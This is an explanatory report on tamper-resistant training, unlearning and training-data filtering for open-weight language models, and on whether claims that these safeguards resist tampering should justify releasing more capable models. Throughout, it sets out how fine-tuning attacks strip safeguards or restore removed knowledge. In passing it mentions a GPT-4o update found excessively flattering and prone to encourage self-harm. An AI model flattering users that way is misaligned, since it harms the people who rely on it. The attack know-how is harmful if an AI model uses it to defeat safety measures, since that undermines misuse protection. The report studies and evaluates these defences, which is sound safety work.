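# Tamper-resistance claims and the release of more capable open-weight AI models

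## How a safety technique could lead to wider access

A trained AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model has learned. A company can keep the file on its own servers and let people send questions to the model through a website or a programming interface (an API), as Anthropic does with Claude. It can also release the model as open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify the weights. Many people call such models "open source", but most developers don't release the training data and code, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

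Researchers have spent several years on techniques that remove dangerous knowledge from a model or make it hard to put back. These techniques are meant to prevent misuse, but they may also indirectly widen access. A developer or government that believes such a technique works may allow a more capable model to be published than it would otherwise have accepted, and the published model would include all its other capabilities.

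### What publication allows, and what the developer gives up

Open weights let a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, a university group study internals that an API hides, and a small firm adapt the model to a language the developer neglected. They also help people who defend computer systems. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used open-weight models to investigate a hack by OpenAI agents. The guardrails on Anthropic's closed models had misclassified the company's reverse engineering as an attack.

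A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer see how people use the model. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could ban and report the accounts because every request to Claude passes through a system Anthropic oversees. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no record of their requests.

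Developers also lose the ability to update or recall a model once they release its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that users were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. A developer can take down the download page, which slows the spread, but existing copies keep working. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later.

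### Tampering, and three places to put a safeguard

People who have a model's weights can tamper with it, which means changing its weights or internal activity to undo a safeguard. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. Researchers often measure tamper resistance by the number of training steps, or updates to the weights, that a safeguard survives. Not every user needs the skill to tamper, because one competent team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for others to download, as Tse and colleagues point out. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of such "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face.

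Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off external filters that screen questions and answers. A safeguard meant to last therefore has to be in the weights, and developers have three main ways to put it there.

In refusal training, the developer changes the finished model's behaviour by training it to decline harmful requests. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, describes the result as a thin layer over knowledge that stays in the weights. Training on a small number of harmful examples is enough to remove that layer.

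In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject, for instance by scrambling the internal activity that text on the subject produces, while holding its performance steady elsewhere. In tamper-resistant training, the developer also simulates attempts to restore the model's knowledge of the subject, and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) did in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. These methods have a poor record so far. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

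In data filtering, the developer removes documents on the dangerous subject before training the model, so the weights hold no knowledge of it to recover and an attacker has to teach the subject from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported resistance to such training for up to 10,000 steps. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

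### Why removing an ability looks free

Much safety research has the awkward side effect of making AI systems more useful. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two ways this can happen: the research helps people get AI systems to do what they want, or it requires advances in particular abilities. Removing virology knowledge from a language model does neither, since it leaves the model knowing less.

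The loss of ability also seems to be limited to what the researchers targeted, at least with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues saw no degradation in unrelated abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in that work, wrote in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) that it did not significantly reduce performance. Tamirisa and colleagues did report that their method reduced general ability, so the institute's description fits filtering better than tamper-resistant training. Anyone who judges research by whether it makes models safer and whether it makes them more capable will therefore see this work as purely beneficial.

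That way of judging leaves out who gets the model. The forum post touches on this with a question about how safety interacts with deployment, and some researchers openly connect the two. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that progress would give "a valuable tool to regulators and model developers", and they called the research crucial for the continued deployment of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends investment in tamper resistance and unlearning to accommodate increasingly advanced open-weight models, though it calls both early-stage. For these writers, wider release is a large part of the purpose, but whether it is also a drawback depends on what spreads and to whom.

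### The argument in four premises

1. A safety technique appears to remove a dangerous ability from a model reliably.
2. A release rule, meaning the test a developer or government applies before it lets weights out, counts that appearance as lower residual risk (the risk judged to remain once safeguards are counted).
3. The developer therefore publishes a more capable model than it otherwise would have.
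4. The model's other abilities spread to people who did not have them.

A safety technique could lead to wider access if it merely appears to remove dangerous abilities reliably, and that appearance comes from tests. Most of the tests are proxy benchmarks, which measure knowledge related to a dangerous ability rather than the ability itself. The one that Tamirisa and colleagues used has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, warned that flawed evaluations can create "a false sense of security" and affect policy and deployment decisions. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They feared that without common tests developers would game evaluations with superficial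 safeguards. The two research results that test whether the appearance of reliable removal is justified are the tamper-resistant training of 2024 and the data filtering of 2025.

At least one written rule supports the second premise. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the social enterprise Concordia AI produced with the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts models into a green zone (publish the weights), a yellow zone (restricted or staged release) and a red zone (suspend release). A model is green only if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the model as released and for versions that others modify, and the residual risk depends largely on whether the safety training survives further training. Under such a rule, good evidence of durability could move a model from yellow to green without any change in its coding ability. The framework also cautions that estimates of residual risk are more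 uncertain for open weights than for a model behind an API, and that decision-makers should treat them as such.

Other proposals could also let safeguards justify wider release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of release decisions, lists "safeguarded weights" among a release committee's options, even though its benchmark case assumes that sophisticated actors can remove default safeguards. Thinking Machines, an American developer, promises in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) to "choose the most open option the evidence supports". It is studying whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence, which it calls an active research question, not an established solution. Government rules that tie release to safeguards are the main test of the second premise outside the companies.

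The "therefore" in the third premise is the hardest part to establish. A safeguard can lead to a release only if something was holding the release back, and often little was. Özcan and colleagues complain that the decision rests solely with developers, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models comparable to gpt-oss within weeks of it without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss did not depend on a durable safeguard either. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the result with other models. This case therefore bears on whether a developer needs a tamper-resistance claim at all. Meta's Muse Spark was closed in April 2026 and open in October, so the question in that case is what changed in between. The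 Chinese developer Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is unclear whether the removal led to the release.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also bears on the fourth premise, because releasing its weights released the rest of its abilities too. How much that matters depends on what people could already get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, so a release may only give people an ability some months earlier than they would otherwise have had it. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so well-resourced groups benefit first. Many of the abilities that spread are beneficial. A looser release rule also need not cancel all the safety a technique provides. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* compares the effect with drivers taking more risks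 once they have seatbelts, which usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it, though competition between companies may change the result.

### When the claim is true, and when it is false

A hypothetical model, Heron, is very good at programming and at research, including reading papers, planning studies and analysing data. It also knows enough virology to worry its developer, whose release rule forbids publishing it. The developer had planned to offer Heron only through an API and publish a weaker model. Instead, it retrains Heron without the virology documents, shows that the new version does no better than guessing on a virology benchmark even after long fine-tuning, and publishes the weights.

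Suppose first that the claim is true, and people who try to restore Heron's virology abilities give up. Its programming and research skills are still available to anyone who can run the model, and nobody monitors how they are used. A clinic uses them to build a scheduling system, and a gang of fraudsters uses them to write malicious software. Heron was trained to refuse such requests, but the developer never claimed that this training would withstand tampering, and it doesn't. The technique worked as promised and only the abilities it didn't target have spread, so any harm comes from the decision to publish the model.

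If the claim is false because the benchmark missed something, a skilled group could restore the virology ability and post the altered model for anyone to download. The targeted ability would then spread along with the others. This would be worse than if the developer had published its weaker model, because the virology would come with a strong research assistant. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a safeguarded model and a stripped one widens with scale. A mistaken claim therefore does more harm when it helps to release a more capable model. If Heron had stayed behind an API, the developer could have patched or withdrawn it.

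A claim can also be true but misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which lacked knowledge of the subject, could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Heron may likewise contain no knowledge of virology but still be able to process virology papers quickly. A release rule that treats a model's lack of knowledge as an inability to help therefore makes an error that no fine-tuning test would reveal.

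*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, another forum post, points out that AI agents are getting better at the engineering that tampering requires, so people can come to need less expertise to tamper with the same weights. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may already take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the difficulty of getting suitable training data would slow anyone down. A claim about Heron's tamper resistance that was correct on the day of release could be wrong a year later, and the developer could not take the weights back.

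## The 2024 method for tamper-resistant training

In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety, Gray Swan AI and several universities published a method for tamper-resistant training called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Existing safeguards did badly in their tests, and most attacks restored the dangerous knowledge that earlier unlearning methods were meant to remove. They presented TAR as the first safeguard for language models to withstand a wide range of such attacks.

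TAR borrows from adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training so that it learns to withstand such attacks. In TAR, the attack is a training run, which makes this harder to do.

### How the method works

The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard to a finished model. To make the model unlearn dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method they call Random Mapping, which pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards random values. This safeguard doesn't have to resist tampering, but they found it crucial to the model's scores before any attack.

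The next stage has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the developer simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the current weights for 64 steps to bring the forbidden knowledge back, which produces a tampered copy of the model. The developer does this with several attacks that use different kinds of data.

In the outer loop, the developer measures how well the tampered copies perform on the forbidden subject and changes the original weights in the way that would have made the copies do worse. The developer then discards the copies and starts another round from the updated weights. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds for dangerous knowledge.

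To find that direction exactly, the developer would have to trace how each original weight affects the outcome through all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, so the developer takes a change that would impair the tampered copy and applies it directly to the original. This shortcut comes from meta-learning, which researchers usually use to find weights that are easy to fine-tune for new tasks, whereas TAR uses it to find weights that are hard to fine-tune for one particular task.

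These two loops alone could ruin the model. As Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be useless. Each round therefore also trains the model on ordinary text and penalises changes in its internal activity on that text, compared with before the loops began.

### The objective

Tamirisa and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation problem. In simpler symbols than theirs, it is:

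$$\min_{\theta}\;\; a \cdot \underset{A}{\text{mean}}\; T\big(A(\theta)\big) \;+\; b \cdot K(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, A is a simulated attack, and A(θ) is the weights of the tampered copy that the attack produces. The mean is over all the simulated attacks. The tamper-resistance loss, T, is low when the tampered copy still does badly on text about the forbidden subject. The retain loss, K, is low when the untampered model still does well on ordinary text. a and b set how much each loss counts. T counted four times as much as K for biology and hacking, and three times as much for chemistry. The developer looks for weights that, on average, resist the simulated attacks and still make a useful model.

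The retain loss has two pieces of its own:

$$K(\theta) = \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\left[\,P(\theta, x) + \lVert h(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The mean is over ordinary texts x. P is the model's error in predicting the next word of x. The second term is the squared distance between h, the model's internal activity on x, and h₀, the activity on x of the model that had only the initial safeguard.

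The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results with a loss that rewarded uncertainty, so that the tampered copy would spread its predictions evenly over the possible next words. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step.

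### What the paper reported

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They made three protected versions, one each for biology, chemistry and hacking, and measured each with the matching part of WMDP, their multiple-choice proxy benchmark, on which guessing scores 25%. They measured general ability with MMLU, which has exam-style questions on 57 subjects, but left out subjects close to the one they were removing. Then they attacked each version with 24 or 26 fine-tuning runs, most of them 500 steps long.

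| | Biology | Chemistry | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, dangerous subject | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Best earlier method, after attack | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Undefended model, general questions | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| TAR, general questions | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

The scores after attack are averages over all the attacks. By this measure, TAR did far better than any earlier method. The attacks undid most of the effect of LLMU, an unlearning technique that was the best of the earlier methods. The TAR models still scored close to chance in chemistry and hacking after the attacks, though their biology scores rose by about seven points.

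An average is more useful for comparing methods than for deciding whether to release a model, because an attacker needs only one attack to work. The biology average would also be about 35% if twenty attacks had failed completely and six had restored everything. Tamirisa and colleagues did publish the results for each attack, and models trained with TAR scored close to random guessing after nearly all of them. They also reported that TAR held up less well against some attacks that differed from those used in training. They expected later work to fix this easily, since they had patched particular weaknesses themselves.

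The general-question rows show that TAR lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points, whereas the earlier unlearning methods lowered it by only a point or two. The paper's abstract understates this loss when it describes TAR as "preserving benign capabilities".

TAR was less effective in a second experiment, in which Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the model keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. After five attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of ten. The evidence for TAR therefore comes mostly from the experiments with dangerous knowledge.

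### The link to open release

Tamirisa and colleagues presented their work as a way to make publishing open-weight models acceptable. They wrote in the abstract that weak safeguards call for "new approaches for enabling the safe release of open-weight LLMs". In the introduction they said progress would help by "ameliorating the dual-use dilemma of open-weight models", the problem that a published model serves harmful purposes as well as good ones.

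They also argued from negligence law, which requires developers to take reasonable precautions against harm they can foresee. If people can easily use a published model to cause serious harm, its developer may have failed in that duty and could be liable. A safeguard that survives tampering would be one such precaution. They returned to the point in the conclusion, writing of ensuring the models' "alignment with regulatory frameworks". California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, when the paper came out.

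The experiments supported a much weaker claim, that one small model answered proxy questions badly after fine-tuning runs of limited length. A court or regulator would want to know whether a determined person could restore a dangerous ability in a model capable enough to worry about. Tamirisa and colleagues said they had shown that progress was possible, not that the problem was solved, but someone who read only the abstract could easily have thought they were claiming to have solved it.

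### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The headline claim in the first version of the paper was resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues, who worked from that version, put the figure at up to 5,000 steps and quote a claim of "extensive red teaming evaluations against 28 test-time adversaries". In the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Tamirisa and colleagues claim only that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", and they give the number of adversaries as 26.

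Tamirisa and colleagues most likely made the change between December 2024 and the conference, because their revised text cites the re-evaluation that Qi and colleagues first posted in December 2024, and that re-evaluation still describes the larger claim. The revised paper also assumes an attacker with "reasonable compute limits", such as 500 steps, which a reader of the first abstract might not have expected.

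Tamirisa and colleagues don't explain the smaller number in the main text. They thank Xiangyu Qi and four of his co-authors for useful discussions, so the re-evaluation probably contributed to the change. A fault in their own data may also have contributed. On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) posted a notice in *tamper-resistance*, their public code repository, disclosing a "data contamination issue" in the instruction-following data they had used to preserve ordinary ability. They had fixed the data and trained a new biology model, which they asked people to use for evaluations. They gave no detail in the notice about what had contaminated the data or how much this had affected the published scores.

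The researchers deserve credit for the disclosure and for narrowing their claim. But the notice came more than two months after the release of the first models, and the reduced step count came later still. A developer that had released a model because it relied on the August paper could not have taken it back in October.

### What happened when others ran the tests

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton University and Google, chose to re-evaluate TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise because the developers of both had clearly stated which attackers they meant to stop and what would count as failure. They tested TAR only on dangerous knowledge in biology. They mainly used the corrected model, as TAR's developers had requested, but also tested the original. They used only the kind of attack that the developers had considered, so their tests were more favourable to both defences than a real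 attack would be.

Qi and colleagues first repeated the developers' own attacks with the developers' own code, but let random factors, such as the order of the training data, vary between runs. Over five runs, this alone made both defences fail. At two of the settings tested for RepNoise, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The RepNoise paper had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 of them. Qi and colleagues could reproduce that result when they removed the randomness, so the original report was accurate but described a lucky case.

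TAR had the same problem. Small changes to the software, the attack settings or the wording of the test questions could also make a defence look much weaker, sometimes enough to contradict its inventors' claims. Qi and colleagues found that models that had supposedly unlearned information often still held it in an easily recoverable form. This is evidence against describing TAR as removing knowledge, since in at least some cases the model kept the knowledge and training only stopped it from showing up on a particular test.

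*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* concluded that neither defence could yet durably protect an open-weight model against an attacker who adapts. One version of its abstract cautions against "over-reliance on such methods in their current state". The paper also allowed that these defences may make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions might do better. Its main recommendation was that developers limit their claims to the attackers they have tested against, and it offered the rating of household safes as a model. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

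Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *TAMPERBENCH*, a common set of tests that lets researchers compare defences under the same conditions. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, and searched for the most effective settings of each attack. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, because a harmful model that can no longer reason well is of little use. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests.

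Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR did slightly better than the rest, lowering the worst score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But the published TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that drop came from the model not following the required answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The total drop is much larger than the 10.6 points on the easier test in the original paper.

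Hossain and colleagues then applied TAR themselves to three models. It reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Tamirisa and colleagues had used, but did not reduce it for the other two. They also tried a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, using mostly harmless data. With tuned settings, one implementation of TAR reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.39 to 0.22. After the full-strength version of the attack, every defended model they had tuned in this way scored at least 0.82.

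These tests measure whether a model refuses, an area where TAR's inventors had claimed only a modest gain, so they are weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge than the re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues. In a preliminary test, Hossain and colleagues also found that a larger model was no harder to tamper with. An undefended Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack.

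### Why trained-in defences erode

By 2026 the failures were common enough to suggest a shared cause, and Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, proposed one. They surveyed fifteen defences, including TAR, and argue that each relies on a limited picture of the attacker. Some defences keep the model stable within a small region around its released weights. Others scramble the internal activity that an attacker would build on, or tie progress on harmful data to a collapse in general ability. TAR belongs to a family that simulates a short attack during training, for which they give a general formula:

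$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_h)$$

The first term, ℒ_align, rewards a safe and useful model. The symbol θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack with harmful data 𝒟_h. R is a penalty for whatever the developer doesn't want in the tampered model. In TAR, the penalty is high when the tampered model makes confident predictions about forbidden text.

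The formula constrains only the weights that the simulated attack reaches, which in TAR's case means up to 64 steps of fine-tuning, so it doesn't cover a real attacker who trains for 65 steps, or 5,000. Some protection did carry over in the original experiments, where most attacks ran for 500 steps, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, and the developer has to test for it.

A developer could respond by simulating longer attacks. Zloczower and colleagues reply that the attacker can always run a longer one. The developer has to commit to one defence before release, whereas the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the released weights and can continue if the first attempt falls short.

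The argument has a limit, because an attacker who needed nearly as much computing power as the original training run would do better to train a new model. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore exclude such attackers from their claim. A defence that worked up to that point would be as durable as it needed to be. But training a model from scratch takes vastly more computing power than 500 steps, and the attackers who matter for a release decision fall somewhere between the two.

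To test their argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the fifteen defences separately to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then ran the same attack on every defended model at three strengths, for 3,375 steps each time, and measured harmfulness and general ability along the way. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it began, with an average rise of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest strength, the defended versions of Llama-3.1 finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

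The count of 72 out of 72 makes the defences look slightly worse than they were, since the smallest rise was only 0.022. The defence VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the model Zephyr, although it had already cut that model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425. In other runs, the attacker got a harmful model that was also much less able. With VAA on the model Qwen3, the general ability score fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker lost much of the model's ability for a fairly small gain. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, with a single set of harmful examples.

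Zloczower and colleagues did not test TAR. Two of the six defences they tested share its look-ahead form, but each simulates only one step of an attack, whereas TAR simulates 64 and so might last longer. They also measured willingness to help, while TAR's best results concerned knowledge. The main evidence against TAR still comes from Qi and colleagues, who broke it without using longer attacks. Zloczower and colleagues add a reason to expect that the next method of this kind will be broken too, even if its inventors avoid the testing mistakes that Qi and colleagues found.

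### What a release rule could infer, then and now

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model with worrying virology knowledge, had read the first TAR paper in August 2024. The developer would have learned that a model's score on biology questions stayed close to chance under 28 kinds of attack, some thousands of steps long. This result could have counted as low residual risk under a rule based on whether safety training survives further training, like the one Tse and colleagues later wrote. Heron would then have moved closer to release.

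Even in 2024, a careful reader had reasons not to go that far. TAR's inventors had run the tests themselves, on a model far less capable than Heron. They had considered only fine-tuning, but someone with the weights can alter a model in other ways. Some of the attacks in their test set had broken earlier versions of TAR, which they had then improved. That is a sensible way to develop a defence, but it makes success against those attacks weaker evidence that TAR would withstand a new one. A sound rule could have treated tamper resistance as worth pursuing without relying on it until someone else had repeated the tests on a model closer to Heron.

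A method like TAR, which reduces general ability, would widen access less than a method that leaves it intact. If TAR reduced Heron's general ability as much as it reduced the small Llama model's, the published version would be noticeably worse at programming and research. Less capability would then spread, and the developer would have less reason to publish the model. The danger is greater if someone can undo the safeguard and recover the lost ability as well. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, on a Llama 2 model protected by a defence called Vaccine, general ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537 during the attack while harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

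Given the evidence available in 2026, a rule should give TAR very little weight. Qi and colleagues accept that it may slow down a careless or hurried attacker, but for competent attackers the rule should treat Heron as if TAR were absent.

A rule could also set better conditions for testing future claims of tamper resistance. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring a defence throughout the attack, tracking the model's general ability as well as its harmfulness, and running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. They also cite an older check from research on fooling image classifiers, in which the tester doubles the length of the attack and concludes that the original test was too short if the attack then succeeds more often. The results from Qi and colleagues also show a need for repeated runs by people other than the inventors, with the decision based on the worst run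 rather than the average.

Even with all of these conditions, it would not be enough for the rule to set a number of fine-tuning steps that a model must resist. A safe rated to resist fifteen minutes of attack is useful because burglars usually have to leave before somebody comes. Nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model, and extra steps may cost very little. A step count could support releasing a model only if it were so high that the attacker would give up or train another model instead.

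All of this concerns safeguards that developers train into a finished model. Hossain and colleagues left out models that had never learned the dangerous material, and none of the six defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested uses such a model. O'Brien and colleagues reported that these models resisted tampering for up to 10,000 steps, and the evidence for that figure has to be judged separately.

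## The 2025 study of filtered training data

TAR is meant to stop people from restoring knowledge that a model has already learned. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried a simpler approach, which was never to give a model the knowledge. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the same text without certain biology documents, and then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Their 2026 ICLR version of the paper has the same main results.

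Several AI companies had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had disclosed what they removed, how much they removed, or how the filtering affected their models. Few researchers outside companies can afford to test the effect. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered this study's training runs. Because only the training data varied between models, O'Brien and his co-authors could attribute differences in the models' behavior to the filter.

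### How the filter works

The filter has two stages. In the first, a program searches each document for 6,178 scientific terms that a language model picked out of papers on subjects such as virology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small text classifier estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain unwanted material. A sentence about covering your cough to avoid spreading pathogens might reach the second stage because of its vocabulary, but the classifier would let it through.

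In one test, the word search alone caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but fewer than 60% of the documents it flagged were about the unwanted subjects. The classifier keeps some of the harmless biology documents that the word search alone would remove. Running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter didn't use the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

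A developer can't apply this filtering to a finished model. Training one of the study's models took about five days on 128 high-end chips, and a leading commercial model takes far more computing. The developer therefore has to choose what to filter before training, its largest expense, or pay to train the model twice.

### What the models knew before any attack

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They measured dangerous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice proxy benchmark that the inventors of TAR had used. They trained only until the unfiltered model got about half of the questions right. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open-weight model of similar size, got 72%.

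O'Brien and colleagues also found that the benchmark is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the four options without the question. They made two stricter versions. One drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way. The other measures which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability of following the question, without ever showing it the options together.

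| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing gives 25% on both biology tests. With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, but the scores alone can't show how much of that came from knowledge rather than leftover shortcuts. The unfiltered model was weak and didn't know much either, so the filter removed a modest amount of knowledge.

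The general scores support the claim that filtering does little harm to a model's overall performance, at least on these tests. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improves a model. The researchers add that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

### After 10,000 steps

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies they list for comparison ran for 3,000 steps, and the TAR paper's ran for 500.

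O'Brien and colleagues published the scores during the attack as curves, without a table of final values. In EleutherAI's own account of the work, they report that every model's score rose, but that the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. They counted a filter as tamper-resistant if the filtered model's score after tampering stayed below that of the unfiltered model.

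This standard is looser than it may appear, because a filtered model could regain much of the missing knowledge and still pass. TAR's inventors had claimed that their models stayed close to chance after most attacks, so the 10,000 steps in one paper and the 500 in the other don't measure the same thing. EleutherAI limits its claim to "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness". It expects filtering to fail against people with enough good data but hopes it will be sufficient against those who have little.

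Filtering's advantage over earlier methods is more impressive. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on a dangerous subject. They left out TAR because it required too much computation and was too delicate. Circuit breaking worked well at first, but a small amount of fine-tuning brought the score back to the unfiltered level. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid it, while the filtered models' biology scores stayed the same. Ordinary users could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, for example when a hospital adapts a model to its own records.

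Filtering did poorly in one tampering test. When the researchers directly manipulated the models' internal activity, the filtered models did surprisingly well on the biology questions if the answer options were shown, but not if they were hidden. The researchers suspect the models had found shortcuts for answering multiple-choice questions.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", since extra steps cost little. They put more hope in the difficulty of getting data. The WMDP datasets and questions had cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers expected material for real weapons work to be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. They also said nobody understands how the effort of assembling such data relates to how well it works.

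### What filtering leaves in place

A model that hasn't learned a subject can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it.

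Circuit breaking helped by making a filtered model answer badly even when it was given the abstract. Filtering and circuit breaking together covered more kinds of attack than either did alone. But none of the tested defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

The researchers also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology to try to improve on filtering alone. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' biology scores.

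Filtering was less useful against general bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained with and without toxic and harmful text. They found that filtering made the models only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and easier to manipulate with certain prompts, but they caution that the models were small, at 1.7 billion parameters. A release rule that accepts filtering for virology would still need separate evidence for fraud or harassment, where a model needs little specialist knowledge to help.

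### Other studies of filtering

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining data. They reported that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% in relative terms and preserved beneficial capabilities.

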